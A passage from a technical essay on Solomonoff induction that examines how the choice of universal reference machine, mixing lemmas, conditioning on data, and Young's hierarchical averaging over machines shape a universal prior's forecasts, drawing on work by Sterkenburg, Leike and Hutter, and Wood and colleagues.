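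The number of extra bits depends on how confident the belief is, but not on how complicated it is. The favored predictor could contain a million bits of weather records, and a V user would still need only seven extra bits to use any of U's other hypotheses. A U user can need far more extra bits to use V's hypotheses, as with the record of a million coin flips, because U's codeword for V has to contain the weather records.

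### Mixing in any hypothesis

The seven-bit machine is a special case of Leike and Hutter's mixing lemma. Let ξ be a universal mixture, ρ any hypothesis, and q and q′ fractions that add up to at most 1, with q above zero. Then qξ + q′ρ is also a universal mixture. The proof multiplies every weight in ξ by q, then adds q′ to the weight of ρ. The new weights are still positive, a program can approximate them from below, and they add up to at most 1. By the theorem of Wood and colleagues, some universal machine has qξ + q′ρ as its prior. Leike and Hutter state the lemma for environments that respond to actions, but the same argument works for sequences.

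We can apply the lemma several times. For example, a forecaster could give 50% to one theory, 30% to another and 15% to a third, and leave 5% for an ordinary universal prior. The descriptions of all other hypotheses then become about 4.3 bits longer, since log₂ 20 is about 4.3. Because q has to be positive, the forecaster has to leave some probability for the rest, but can hold any computable belief with any degree of confidence short of certainty.

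The lemma also has a converse, which follows from the definition of a universal machine. If V has a c-bit codeword for U, it behaves like U on a fraction 2^(−c) of tapes. On the remaining tapes, V's output follows some list of probabilities ρ, and a program can approximate these from below by running V on those tapes. So

M_V(x) = 2^(−c) M_U(x) + (1 − 2^(−c)) ρ(x).

Every change of reference machine therefore amounts to mixing one hypothesis, ρ, into the old prior. Even when c is 100 and ρ has almost all the weight, the new user need not be confident of anything in particular, because ρ may itself be a mixture of every hypothesis.

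### Setting the early forecasts

The favored predictor can be any computable assignment of probabilities to strings. It could be a single scientific theory or a person's entire set of expectations about the data, even if some of them are foolish.

Someone who commits the gambler's fallacy might give the first bit 50–50 odds and then always give a 90% probability to the next bit being different from the last one. V can imitate this person closely by reading seventy-one bits instead of seven, which gives U a weight of 2^(−71), or about 4 × 10^(−22). The gambler considers nineteen zeros and nineteen ones the least probable strings of nineteen bits, and gives each a probability of 0.5 × 0.1¹⁸, which is 5 × 10^(−19). Even after one of these strings, U's share of the updated weight is below 0.001, so all of the V user's first twenty forecasts are within 0.001 of the gambler's, whatever the bits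 turn out to be.

The same method works for any table of forecasts for the first n bits, as long as no forecast is exactly 0 or 1. We need only make U's weight much smaller than the smallest probability the table gives to a string. If the designer has no views about what happens after bit n, the favored predictor can follow the table through bit n and then run U afresh. The user will eventually learn any computable pattern, with a regret of at most k bits relative to a U user, where k is the number of bits V reads.

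The match can be as close as we like but not exact. Because of the missing probability, as Sterkenburg notes, a universal mixture's probabilities for all the strings of a given length add up to less than 1. (Some dominant priors have no such shortfall at the start, but no universal machine produces them.)

This freedom brings universal priors closer to the view they were supposed to improve on, which Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter calls the Bayesian establishment view. On that view, rationality requires coherent probabilities and updating on evidence but leaves the starting point open, so the prior expresses assumptions that have no absolute justification. Sterkenburg contrasts this with some advocates' claims that Solomonoff's prior may solve the problem of induction. Universality does rule out starting points that give any hypothesis a weight of zero, but it hardly constrains the forecasts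 for the first twenty bits, or even the first million.

### One prior has many lists of weights

Different lists of weights can produce the same prior. Suppose that a universal mixture includes the fair coin, the all-zeros hypothesis, and a blend that gives each string the average of its probabilities under the other two. The blend is a hypothesis because a machine can use one random bit to select which of the other two to follow. If we move 0.2 of the weight from the blend, giving 0.1 each to the coin and the all-zeros hypothesis, the probability of every string stays the same. The two lists therefore describe the same prior but give the coin different weights.

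So the weight of 127/128 that the seven-bit machine gives the favored predictor describes how that machine divides up its tapes. Another machine with the same prior could divide them differently. The prior itself determines the forecasts and the largest constant by which it dominates each hypothesis.

Sterkenburg uses this freedom to answer an argument of Hutter's. Hutter proposed giving the i-th hypothesis a weight of 2^(−K(i)), where K(i) is the complexity of the number i. He argued that this choice is optimal because these weights are at least a constant multiple of any other weights that a program can approximate from below. But the mixture with Hutter's weights is itself a hypothesis, so every universal prior includes it with some positive weight w. We can take w from that hypothesis and divide it among all the hypotheses in proportion to 2^(−K(i)). The prior is unchanged, and the i-th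 hypothesis now has a weight of at least w × 2^(−K(i)). Every universal prior can therefore be written with weights that are optimal in Hutter's sense, including one that is almost certain of the gambler's fallacy. Sterkenburg concludes that this kind of optimality is meaningless.

A similar rearrangement shows that requiring the weights to be computable and to add up to exactly 1 excludes no priors. We give every hypothesis a computable weight below its original one. The rest of the original mixture becomes one more hypothesis with its own computable weight, and the hypothesis that nothing is ever printed gets the weight still needed to reach a total of 1.

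### Replacing the coin flips

The usual definition of a universal prior involves two choices, the machine and the fair coin that supplies its input. Sterkenburg's main result is that the second choice makes no difference to which priors we can get. The input can come from any computable source that is continuous, meaning that no single infinite sequence has a positive probability. If we use such a source with all the universal machines that suit it, we get exactly the same set of priors as with a fair coin. (A machine suits a source if none of its codewords has probability zero.)

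If a coin lands on 1 nine times out of ten, the codeword 0 has a probability of 0.1 and a codeword of twenty-one ones has a probability of about 0.109, so the longer codeword gets more weight. We can still reproduce any universal prior with this coin by choosing codewords whose probabilities add up to the weights we want.

The source has to be continuous so that we can build any weight from small pieces of probability. With the biased coin, these pieces can be as small as we need because the probability of any particular string shrinks toward zero as the string gets longer. If the source always produced ones, each machine would have only one possible output.

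The flips after the codeword are also biased. The machine can produce fair bits from them by reading them in pairs, treating 01 as a 0 and 10 as a 1, and ignoring 00 and 11. This works because 01 and 10 are equally likely, each with probability 0.09. The full proof covers every continuous source and uses a fixed-point argument to ensure that the resulting machine has a codeword for every other machine.

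This affects two common justifications for universal priors, both of which go back to Solomonoff's 1964 paper. Under the principle of indifference, we should treat all inputs of the same length as equally probable if we have no reason to prefer one to another. Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses, here meaning those with shorter descriptions. Both justifications rely on the fair coin, which gives equal probabilities to strings of equal length and higher probabilities to shorter strings. Since other sources lead to the same priors, Sterkenburg argues that these features belong to one way of writing the definition, not to the priors themselves.

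*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* takes the opposite view and offers a justification of Occam's razor. It assumes that a uniformly random program generated our world, and shows that hypotheses with short descriptions then get exponentially more weight. The derivation is correct for any fixed machine, and it doesn't contradict Sterkenburg's theorem, which lets us change the machine along with the coin. But the derivation doesn't specify which machine to use, and on a suitable machine a million-bit weather archive has a one-bit codeword. If the only rule is to favor short programs on some universal machine, a forecaster can satisfy it with any universal prior.

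Large differences in codeword length persist between machines that can emulate each other with short programs, so a weaker preference for simplicity remains. Suppose each of two machines can emulate the other with a 100-bit program, and on one of them hypothesis A has a 10-bit codeword while the shortest codeword for B has 1,000 bits. On the other machine, A needs at most 110 bits and B at least 900, so A is still much simpler. But for any particular A and B, some other machine reverses the order, and we need a reason from outside the definition of a universal prior to exclude it.

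In one sense, every prior over infinitely many hypotheses favors simple ones. The weights add up to at most 1, so no more than a hundred hypotheses can have a weight of 1% or more, and if the hypotheses are listed in order of increasing complexity, the weights must eventually become very small. The same is true of any other order, including one that puts very complicated hypotheses first.

In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2016) concludes that the argument from Solomonoff's theory cannot justify Occam's razor. He argues that the apparent preference for simplicity is an assumption of effectiveness, roughly that a program could generate the patterns in the data. I think this is right about universal priors as a class. Anyone who wants a preference for short programs in the ordinary sense has to argue for it when choosing the machine.

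### Averaging over machines

In August 2026, Young proved that if we give each universal machine a weight and take the weighted average of their priors, the result is always the prior of a single universal machine. So someone who can't decide between machines can't avoid the choice by using all of them.

For two machines, a third machine can read one bit and then run the first machine if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. Its prior is the equal average of theirs. For an infinite list of machines, the average is a universal mixture if it gives positive weight to even one universal prior, because that prior contains every hypothesis and the average therefore gives each of them positive weight. By the theorem of Wood and colleagues, some machine produces this average.

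The average also depends on the weights we give the machines. The two toy languages gave bit 11 a 99.8% and a 0.2% probability of being 0, and averaging their priors equally gives 50%. Weighting the first language 90% and the second 10% gives about 90%. Averaging replaces the choice of machine with a choice of weights, which changes the forecast just as much. Young accepts this, writing that the averaged prior depends on the weights in the same way that Solomonoff's prior depends on the machine.

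One might still hope that averages over all universal machines form a special, more moderate group of priors. Young's theorem rules this out too, because every universal prior is an average of this kind. Take any universal prior ξ, and let A be some average over all the universal machines. A is a hypothesis, so it appears in ξ with some positive weight. If we remove part of that weight, say δ, and rescale what is left, we get another universal mixture, ξ′. Then

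ξ = (1 − δ) ξ′ + δA.

Since ξ′ is a universal prior, it is the prior of one of the machines in the average. So we can get ξ by multiplying all the weights in A by δ and adding 1 − δ to the weight of that machine. The dogmatic priors and the gambler's prior are averages over every universal machine, with most of the weight on unhelpful machines. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't always provide a way to find them.

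Young shows that the set of possible averages stays the same if the list of machines also includes some or all of the non-universal ones, provided that it includes every universal machine. We therefore don't need a list of only the universal machines, which no program can produce because there is no general test for whether a machine is universal. Young introduced these averages to model how a predictor learns from a dataset, where the data shift the weights from some machines to others.

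## When is conditioning on data the same as changing the machine?

Choosing a different machine can change a forecaster's expectations, and so can data. We can build any change made by data into a new machine, up to a constant factor. We can also train a universal machine on data until it imitates another one, but the known method gives only an approximate match over a limited number of bits.

Researchers have proposed both conditioning on data and changing the reference machine as ways to supply background knowledge. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) describes two methods. One is to write the knowledge on an extra input tape, so that hypotheses that are simple relative to it get short descriptions. The other is to put the knowledge before the observations and predict how the combined string continues. Solomonoff (2008), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*,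 recommends changing the reference machine by adding short definitions of concepts that the researcher expects to need. If the source of the data has a k-bit description, the expected total squared error of his method is less than k ln 2. Definitions that shorten the description from 1,000 bits to 400 therefore lower this bound from about 693 to about 277.

### Building the data into a machine

Let U be a universal machine with prior M, and let x be the data. We define a new machine, U_x, which runs U on U_x's input tape. Once U's output begins with x, U_x prints whatever U prints next. If U's output conflicts with x or stops before x is complete, U_x prints nothing. For example, if x is 01, U_x prints 101 when U prints 01101 and nothing when U prints 00.

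The output of U_x begins with y exactly when the output of U begins with xy. So for every non-empty y, U_x gives y the probability M(xy).

U_x is also universal. For any machine T, U has a codeword for the machine that prints x and then runs T. When the tape begins with that codeword, U prints x followed by T's output, and U_x removes the x, so U_x behaves exactly like T. No two of these codewords conflict, because they were already codewords on U.

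Wood and colleagues' definition of a universal machine also requires the machine to output nothing when its input tape does not begin with a codeword. U_x may break this rule, since U can print x in many ways besides running a machine of the form "print x, then run T". Young shows that dropping the rule does not add any new priors. For U_x, this is because it has a codeword for U, so its prior mixes M with one other hypothesis. By the mixing lemma, the result is a universal mixture.

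### The missing factor

The probability that U_x gives to y is M(xy), but the posterior, which is the U user's probability after seeing x, is M(xy)/M(x). Suppose that M(x) = 0.05, M(x0) = 0.03 and M(x1) = 0.01. The two forecasters then have these probabilities:

| | Next bit is 0 | Next bit is 1 | No next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| U_x, before any data | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| U, after seeing x | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
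| Either one, after normalizing | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

U_x prints nothing on 96% of tapes, because on 95% U's output does not begin with x, and on another 1% U prints x and then stops. Someone who uses U and has already seen x can rule out the 95%. Of the remaining 5% of tapes, U stops after x on a fifth.

This difference affects only the first forecast. Suppose the next bit is 0, and M(x00) is 0.018. The U_x user, who has seen 0, and the U user, who has seen x0, now both give another 0 a probability of 0.018/0.03, or 0.6. Their later forecasts also agree exactly, because M(x) no longer appears in the calculation. The U_x user's total loss on the new data stays about 4.3 bits (log₂ 20) higher than the U user's, which is the loss the U user had already incurred on x.

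Normalizing rescales the probabilities at each step so that they sum to 1, which removes even this difference. U_x and U then both give 0.75 and 0.25. If you always normalize, conditioning on x is the same as switching to U_x.

But Hutter notes that a normalized universal prior is no longer lower semicomputable, so no machine produces it from coin flips. A program can still produce estimates that converge to the normalized values, but the estimates may go down as well as up. Normalizing therefore makes the two forecasters agree, but neither then uses a prior that a machine can encode.

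### Why we cannot just divide by M(x)

To get the posterior from U_x, we would need to multiply all its probabilities by 1/M(x), which is 20 in the example. But no program can compute M(x), even for a single fixed x.

Suppose that a program could. We could then determine whether any given computation ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do in general. Consider a machine that ignores its input, runs the computation, and prints x if the computation finishes. Say that U's codeword for this machine has 50 bits. If the computation finishes, this codeword contributes 2^(−50) to M(x). We run the search that approximates M(x) from below until its total is within 2^(−51) of the true value. If the search has not counted the codeword by then, the computation never finishes, because adding 2^(−50) would take the total above M(x). (It follows that M(x) cannot be exactly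 0.05, so the numbers in the example must be rounded.)

A machine that used estimates of M(x) could print 0 on too many of its tapes, and it cannot erase what it has printed. Suppose its search has found all the programs for x0, whose probabilities total 0.03, but only 0.04 of the 0.05 for x. Its best estimate of the posterior probability of a 0 is then 0.03/0.04 = 0.75. If it prints 0 on three-quarters of its tapes, it exceeds the correct share, which is 0.03/0.05 = 0.6.

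### Getting as close as we like

We can approximate the conditional probabilities M(xy)/M(x) without knowing M(x) exactly. We choose a rational number k slightly below 1/M(x) and multiply every probability M(xy) by k. The new probabilities are lower semicomputable, and they add up to at most 1 because kM(x) is less than 1. They still include a positive multiple of M, from the tapes that begin with U_x's codeword for U. By the mixing lemma, they form a universal mixture, so some universal machine has them as its prior.

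With k = 19.8, that machine gives the next bit a 0.594 probability of being 0 and 0.198 of being 1, compared with 0.6 and 0.2 for the posterior. Every string gets 99% of its posterior probability, so the machine's user has a regret of about 0.015 bits relative to the U user, all of it on the first bit. A larger k can bring that percentage as close to 100% as we like.

This proves that the machine exists but doesn't give a general way to find it. To choose k, we need a number slightly above M(x), and the search produces only numbers below it. A procedure that found a suitable k for every tolerance would compute M(x).

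### Exact equality for a single string

Sterkenburg's proof that a universal prior's forecasts are not lower semicomputable uses the forecasts after infinitely many different strings, so it leaves open whether the posterior after one particular string x can be exactly the prior of some machine. The published results do not appear to settle this, but two constructions show that the answer depends on the original machine.

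In the first, equality fails. Let M₀ be any universal prior, and let s = M₀(0) + M₀(00). We mix 1% of M₀ with a hypothesis under which the output is sometimes 0 or 00 and then stops. We choose that hypothesis so that the mixture M has

M(0) = 0.25 + 0.1s and M(00) = 0.125 + 0.01s.

This is possible because subtracting M₀'s 1% share leaves 0.25 + 0.09M₀(0) + 0.1M₀(00) for the string 0 and 0.125 + 0.01M₀(0) for the string 00, and a program can approximate both from below. After a 0, the posterior probability of another 0 is (0.125 + 0.01s)/(0.25 + 0.1s), which falls from 0.5 when s is 0 to about 0.39 when s is 1. Approximating s from below therefore approximates the posterior from above. If the posterior were also some machine's prior, we could approximate it from below as well. We could then compute s, and from s we could compute M₀(0), which is impossible.

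In the second construction, equality holds. Let V be any universal machine, and U₀ another. We build a machine that starts by reading two bits and then does one of three things:

- If the bits are 00, it prints 0 and runs V on the rest of the tape.
- If they are 01, it runs U₀. If U₀'s first output bit is 1, it lets U₀ continue. If that bit is 0, it prints the 0, abandons U₀, and runs V on the flips that U₀ has not yet read.
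- If they are 10 or 11, it prints nothing.

Whenever the output begins with 0, the rest comes from V running on fresh coin flips, so the posterior after a 0 is exactly V's prior.

We still have to show that the prior before the 0 is universal, since this machine cannot directly emulate machines whose later output depends on bits they read before printing a 0. But V can emulate a machine that prints whatever U₀ would print after a 0. The prior therefore contains a small multiple of U₀'s prior on strings that begin with 0 and a larger multiple on strings that begin with 1. If we subtract the smaller multiple everywhere, the remainder is still lower semicomputable. So the prior is a universal mixture, and some universal machine produces it.

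### What irrelevant data can cost

Building data into a machine might seem risky if the data turn out to be irrelevant. For example, if x is a record of a million coin flips, U_x can emulate U only with a codeword that contains x and is therefore about a million bits long. Someone who starts with U_x could then have a regret of about a million bits relative to someone who starts with U.

Nearly all of that regret comes from the missing factor. If U has a c-bit codeword for "print x, then run U", then M(xy) is at least 2^(−c) M(y). Dividing by M(x) shows that a person who has seen x has a regret of at most c + log₂ M(x) bits on the new data, relative to a U user who has not seen x. In the example, c is a million bits for x, plus 31 bits to mark where x ends in the simple self-delimiting code, plus the fixed length of the instruction to print x and run U. For all but about one in a thousand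 records of coin flips, −log₂ M(x) is at least a million minus ten, so the regret is at most 41 bits plus the length of that instruction.

*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* similarly argues that extra knowledge on the extra input tape cannot make the true hypothesis more complex by more than a constant, because a program can always ignore the tape.

### Imitating another machine by training

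Now suppose we must keep U, but we want its user to have the expectations of a V user. We can show the user a training string before the real data begin. This string has to make V's expectations reasonable for someone who uses U.

We choose a horizon of n bits and make a finite table of V's normalized forecasts, rounded to a few digits, for every situation that can arise in those n bits. Then we imagine a source that generates successive n-bit blocks, drawing each one independently according to the table. This source is computable, so U has a codeword for it, whose length we call c bits.

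The U user's average regret relative to the source adds up to at most c bits over all the blocks, by the argument behind the convergence theorem. So at least one of the first N blocks has an average regret of at most c/N bits. That average is over all the ways the earlier blocks could have turned out, so at least one string of earlier blocks gives a regret no higher than the average. We train on that string. Pinsker's inequality then guarantees that the U user's probability for any event in the next block differs from the table's by at most the square root of 0.35c/N.

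If c is 100, then 3,500 blocks are enough to bring every difference below about 0.1, and 350,000 blocks bring it below about 0.01. But c may be much larger. With a horizon of 20 bits, the table has about a million forecasts, which take about ten million bits to write down at ten bits each. The bound for a tolerance of 0.1 is then about 360 million blocks, or seven billion bits. Far fewer blocks are enough when a short program can generate the table, as with the gambler's fallacy.

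### Where the imitation ends

The match holds only up to the horizon. Suppose a V user is almost certain that the data will be all zeros or all ones, and considers the two equally likely. With a horizon of 20 bits, the training string is a random series of blocks, each all zeros or all ones. A U user who has seen enough blocks will expect 20 zeros or 20 ones next, with about equal probability, as the V user does.

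After twenty zeros arrive, the V user is nearly certain that every later bit will be 0. The U user has learned that each block is a new draw, so they give the twenty-first bit about a 50% chance of being 0. A longer horizon would only delay the disagreement.

Even before the horizon, two probabilities can differ only slightly but have a large ratio. If the tolerance is 0.01, V might give some string a probability of one in a million while the trained U gives it one in a thousand. The loss on that string would then be about ten bits lower with U than with V.

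It is also hard to make some hypotheses very improbable by training. Consider a machine that reads a number ℓ, runs U until it has printed ℓ bits, and then prints zeros forever. If U has an h-bit codeword for this machine, then after any ℓ-bit training string, a user of U gives "only zeros from now on" a probability of at least 2^(−(h + K)), where K is the number of bits needed to write down ℓ. The bound holds because the machine predicts the training string as well as U does, so training does not lower the machine's probability. Wood and colleagues use nearly the same construction to put a lower bound on the probability that the output stops after a given string.

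In the simple self-delimiting code, any number below 2^85 takes at most 100 bits. So a user of U who has seen fewer than 2^85 (about 4 × 10²⁵) bits of training data always gives "only zeros from now on" a probability of at least 2^(−h−100). A designer can easily build a machine V whose user gives zeros forever a lower probability than that. V reads h + 101 bits, runs U if all of them are zero, and otherwise prints fair coin flips.

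An exact converse would say that every universal prior is the posterior of U after some finite string. A version of this is true if we can choose the trained machine to suit V. The second construction in the discussion of exact equality gives, for every V, a universal machine whose posterior after a single 0 is exactly V's prior. The question appears to be open when U is fixed first. A counting argument cannot settle it, because the finite strings and the universal priors are both countably infinite. But the limit on "only zeros from now on" shows that for some V, any string that worked would have to be longer than anyone could ever read.

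### Learning from separate sequences

So far, the data have been one string, which the new data continued. Often the data are separate examples instead, such as a collection of documents. A forecaster who runs U afresh for each document learns nothing from one document about the next. Young's hierarchical Solomonoff induction addresses this by having the forecaster learn which machine to use.

The forecaster starts with a weight for each machine. After a sequence x arrives, the forecaster multiplies each machine's weight by the probability that machine gave x. It then forecasts the next sequence by averaging the machines' priors using the new weights. Each machine restarts for each sequence, so only the weights carry information from one sequence to the next.

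In the first toy language, the codeword for "all zeros" is three bits long and the codeword for "ten zeros, then ones" is twelve. In the second, the lengths are swapped. Suppose a forecaster gives the two languages equal weight and, as before, we ignore all other hypotheses. The first sequence is ten zeros followed by a one. The second language assigned this a probability of 1/8 and the first assigned it 1/4,096, so the odds are now 512 to 1 in favor of the second language.

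| Sequences of ten zeros and a one seen so far | Odds on the second language | Probability that bit 11 of the next sequence is 1, after ten zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 512 to 1 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 262,144 to 1 | 99.8% |

The first ten bits of a sequence do not help the forecaster decide between the languages, but earlier sequences can. After two of them, the forecaster has almost the same expectations as someone who used the second language from the start.

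Young shows that after any finite collection of sequences, the updated average is again the prior of some universal machine. This holds because every universal machine gives every string a positive probability, so no machine's weight ever falls to zero. Young describes this as a Solomonoff predictor "updating its UTM" (universal Turing machine). The missing factor appears here too, because the weights shrink with each sequence and Young does not normalize them. Dividing them by their total would make them impossible to approximate from below.

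The method has a regret bound like the one for single strings. If the machine that generates the data has a starting weight of 2^(−100), the forecaster's regret relative to that machine is less than 100 bits over the whole collection. Over 1,000 sequences, that averages less than 0.1 bits per sequence.

Young's theorem on averages implies that the starting average has the same prior as a single machine, but that machine alone does not determine how the forecaster will learn. Let C be the machine that reads one bit to choose between the first language and the second, then runs the one chosen. For the first sequence, a forecaster who uses C makes the same forecasts as one who gives the two languages equal weight. Suppose that sequence is ten zeros followed by a one, and the next sequence also begins with ten zeros. The forecaster who started with equal weights now gives a 99.6% chance that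 a one comes next. The forecaster who puts all the weight on C runs it afresh for the new sequence and still gives 50%. To learn across sequences, we need to specify the weights on the machines as well as the prior they produce.

Solomonoff's 2008 paper, which Young does not cite, contains an earlier version of this idea. It defines a universal distribution for unordered sets of strings by weighting each hypothesis based on its shortest description, then multiplying the probabilities that the hypothesis assigns to the strings in the set. In one of Solomonoff's examples, the set contains acceptable sentences in some language, and the hypotheses are possible grammars. The grammars that best fit the known sentences have the most influence on whether a new sentence counts as acceptable. Young's calculation has the same form but averages over universal machines instead of individual hypotheses.

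### Separate sequences or one long string?

A simpler way to learn from a collection is to join all the sequences into one string and condition U on it. Young objects that joining them can add information that the sequences do not contain. For instance, if the collection is sorted alphabetically, U may learn the sorting rule and predict that the next sequence will come later in the alphabet, which would be a mistake if that sequence is a new random draw. The predictor may also settle on programs more complicated than the one that generated the sequences.

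Young's method gives the same result whatever order the data come in. It is motivated by a theorem Bruno de Finetti published in 1931 about infinite sequences of observations whose probability does not depend on their order. Any such sequence behaves as if someone had first picked a distribution at random and then drawn every observation independently from it. Young's weights on machines correspond to the random choice of distribution. Mathematicians have proved a computable version of the theorem for real numbers, and Young assumes, without proof, that it extends to lower semicomputable semimeasures on strings. The claim that the method is ideal for learning from datasets depends partly on this assumption and partly on the order of the data being irrelevant.

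An ideal predictor loses only a limited amount by joining the sequences. If every sequence has length n, Young's whole procedure is a single hypothesis about the joined string, namely that a machine picked according to the starting weights produced it, restarting on fresh coin flips every n bits. U has a codeword for this hypothesis, so the U user's regret relative to Young's forecaster is at most the length of that codeword, however large the collection grows. Unlike Young's forecaster, the U user can also learn from the order of the sequences if it carries information.

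This drawback may be more serious for real systems. Young cites a 2024 experiment by Yu Zhao and colleagues on training language models, which often see several documents packed into one long input. The models did better when they could not use earlier, unrelated documents in the same input to predict the current one. As Young notes, the result fits the case for updating on separate sequences, but it could also arise because limited models struggle to ignore irrelevant text. An ideal predictor would learn to ignore it with only a bounded extra loss.

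## Can a change of machine rule out a hypothesis?

A designer can make a hypothesis as improbable as they like by choosing the machine, but cannot give it a weight of zero, because every universal machine has a codeword for some machine that generates the hypothesis. No finite string has probability zero either.

Neither building a machine that will not run a particular program nor refuting a hypothesis with data removes a pattern from the forecaster's future expectations. Conditioning on a statement about the future can remove one, so no universal machine can reproduce the result exactly.

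### Deleting programs

Suppose U has a twelve-bit codeword for the all-zeros machine. A designer who wants to exclude that hypothesis builds V, which works like U except that it prints nothing when the tape begins with those twelve bits.

V is still universal because U has a codeword for itself, say of 20 bits, and V treats tapes that begin with it exactly as U does. So on V, those 20 bits followed by any of U's codewords do what that codeword does on U. The 20 bits followed by the deleted 12-bit codeword therefore form a 32-bit codeword for the all-zeros machine. Young notes that every universal machine has infinitely many codewords for each machine, for the same reason. If the fair coin has a six-bit codeword, as before, a V user reaches even odds between the coin and the zeros after about 26 zeros instead of six, or sooner if a shorter codeword for the all-zeros machine survives.

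The designer could go further and keep only the tapes that begin with the 20-bit codeword for U. The machine then prints nothing on 99.9999% of tapes, and its prior is 2^(−20) M_U(x). As with U_x, the constant factor affects only the first forecast.

We could also work with the weighted list of hypotheses instead of the codewords, and remove "all zeros" from the list. The list still contains M_U, say with a weight of 1%. M_U is the sum of 1/4,096 times "all zeros" and a remainder, so we can split half of that 1% into these two parts. This puts "all zeros" back on the list with a weight of about one in a million, leaves every other hypothesis with a positive weight, and changes no string's probability. The shortened list therefore already described a universal mixture. Young's theorem on averages is the extreme case, in which only the universal priors are left on the list.

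Hypotheses similar to the deleted one would also remain. For example, "a trillion zeros, then a one" makes the same predictions as "all zeros" for the first trillion bits.

### Refuting a hypothesis with data

When a 1 arrives, the weight of the all-zeros hypothesis falls to zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it again. The hypothesis's forecast also becomes undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero. Sterkenburg, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Kevin Kelly, says that the predictor would "go into a coma", and notes that it drops out of the mixture.

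Yet after any data x, every continuation y has positive probability, even a million zeros. Conditioning on x is also the same, up to a constant factor, as switching to the universal machine U_x, which gives every hypothesis a positive weight. So the data seem to have eliminated no hypothesis, which conflicts with the fact that they also seem to have eliminated one.

"All zeros" can describe the whole string or only the part after x. The 1 refuted the first hypothesis. The second is equivalent to the hypothesis that the whole string is x followed by zeros, which predicted the data correctly. For every program that the data refute, another program prints x and then runs the refuted one, so the same pattern remains possible for future data.

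For example, suppose nineteen zeros arrive. With the codewords above, the odds are 8,192 to 1 in favor of "all zeros" over the coin. Then a 1 arrives and rules out "all zeros". If U has a 30-bit codeword for "nineteen zeros, a one, then zeros forever", the coin leads that hypothesis by only 16 to 1. Four more zeros make the odds even, and another ten put the new hypothesis ahead by 1,024 to 1.

When learning from separate sequences, Young's method restarts every machine for each sequence, so a program cannot stay consistent with the data by printing the earlier sequences first. A single sequence that contains a 1 permanently removes the all-zeros machine. But Young's average also contains universal machines, which never lose all their weight. Each of them gives some probability to a new sequence of zeros, so the forecaster still does too.

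### Conditioning on an event in the future

Suppose a trustworthy source tells us that bit 1000 will be 1. To condition on this event, E, we give each string x the probability M(x and E)/M(E). The numerator is the probability that the output begins with x and has a 1 in position 1000. Every string with a 0 in that position now has probability zero, so no universal machine has this prior.

Conditioning on data also gives probability zero to strings that conflict with x. This is harmless because x comes first, so the forecaster can drop it and forecast only what follows. Leaving bit 1000 out of the record and forecasting only the other bits would likewise ensure that no string has probability zero, but the new prior would still not be universal. E also implies that the output reaches bit 1000, so the new prior leaves no chance of the output stopping earlier, and Wood and colleagues proved that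 every universal prior leaves some chance of stopping after each string.

A universal machine can come very close, however. We run U, hold back its output until bit 1000 appears, and release the output only if that bit is 1. As with data, we then multiply the resulting probabilities by a constant slightly below 1/M(E), which gives a hypothesis ρ. By the mixing lemma, some universal machine has the prior

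(1 − 2^(−100)) ρ(x) + 2^(−100) M(x).

This machine's user is nearly certain of E, and ordinary evidence does little to change that. Suppose the first 999 bits are all zeros, and U has a 30-bit codeword for "zeros everywhere except for a one in position 1000". The user's odds that the next bit is 1 are still at least 2^70 to 1.

A machine that runs U and overwrites bit 1000 with a 1 would be simpler to build, but it would leave the probabilities of the other bits unchanged, even when E implies something about them. Suppose a forecaster gives "all zeros" and "all ones" a probability of 50% each. If they learn that bit 1000 will be 1, they should become certain that the first bit is also 1. With the overwriting machine, they would still give the first bit a 50% chance of being 0.

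Some events are incompatible with a universal prior even though they leave every finite string possible. One example is the event that a 1 eventually appears, which is consistent with any finite run of zeros. The probability that the output begins with n zeros and has a 1 somewhere later shrinks toward zero as n grows, because every output that contains a 1 has its first 1 at some finite position. But a universal prior's probability for n zeros never falls below a fixed positive number, which is at least 1/4,096 in our example. So conditioning on this event rules out the all-zeros hypothesis without ruling out any finite string. On an endless run of zeros, the total loss of a forecaster who conditions on the event grows without limit, but extremely slowly, because hypotheses such as "a googol zeros, then a one" have fairly short codewords and are still possible after a trillion zeros.

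### Assuming that the output never stops

A forecaster might want to assume that the data will go on forever. To condition on this, we discard all programs whose output is finite and rescale the rest. Every finite string keeps a positive probability. But the new prior gives zero probability to the data ending, so by the result of Wood and colleagues it is not the prior of any universal machine.

Assuming that the output never stops is stronger than the step-by-step normalization described earlier. Suppose a machine reads one coin flip. If the flip is 0, it prints ten zeros and stops, and if the flip is 1, it prints ones forever. Normalizing at each step leaves the first output bit at 50–50, since no probability is missing until after the tenth bit. Someone who assumes that the output never stops is certain that the first output bit is 1.

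The prior that discards finite outputs is also much harder to compute than the normalized prior. A program can produce estimates that converge to the normalized prior, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that for some universal machines, no program can do this for the prior that discards finite outputs.

Their proof constructs such a machine. For each number n, the machine has a special program that prints n + 1 ones and a zero, then runs an endless series of searches, printing another zero whenever a search succeeds. We can choose the searches so that this program prints forever exactly when the n-th computer program finishes on every possible input. The machine's other programs come in pairs whose outputs are bitwise opposites. As a result, the probability of n + 1 ones and a zero exceeds that of n + 1 zeros and a one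 by 2^(−n−2) if the special program prints forever, and equals it otherwise. If we had estimates that converged to these probabilities, we could use them to determine, in the limit, which programs finish on every input. Logicians have proved that no procedure can do that, even in the limit.

We used the mixing lemma to get close to the conditional prior for bit 1000, but we cannot do the same for these machines, because the lemma requires a hypothesis that a program can approximate from below.

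The usual formula for conditioning on an event E divides by M(E), so we cannot use it when E has probability zero. One such event is that the data will follow a particular uncomputable sequence forever. M gives every finite beginning of that sequence a positive probability, but these probabilities shrink to zero. If E instead consists of two uncomputable sequences, we could try comparing the probabilities of their first n bits, but the ratio need not converge as n grows.

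### Making a whole class improbable

A designer who cannot exclude a class of hypotheses can still make it very improbable. Let ρ now be a weighted sum of the hypotheses the designer wants to allow. The formula is the same as before:

M_V(x) = (1 − 2^(−100)) ρ(x) + 2^(−100) M(x).

This machine is the seven-bit machine with 100 bits instead of seven, so every forbidden hypothesis still has a codeword at most 100 bits longer than its codeword on U.

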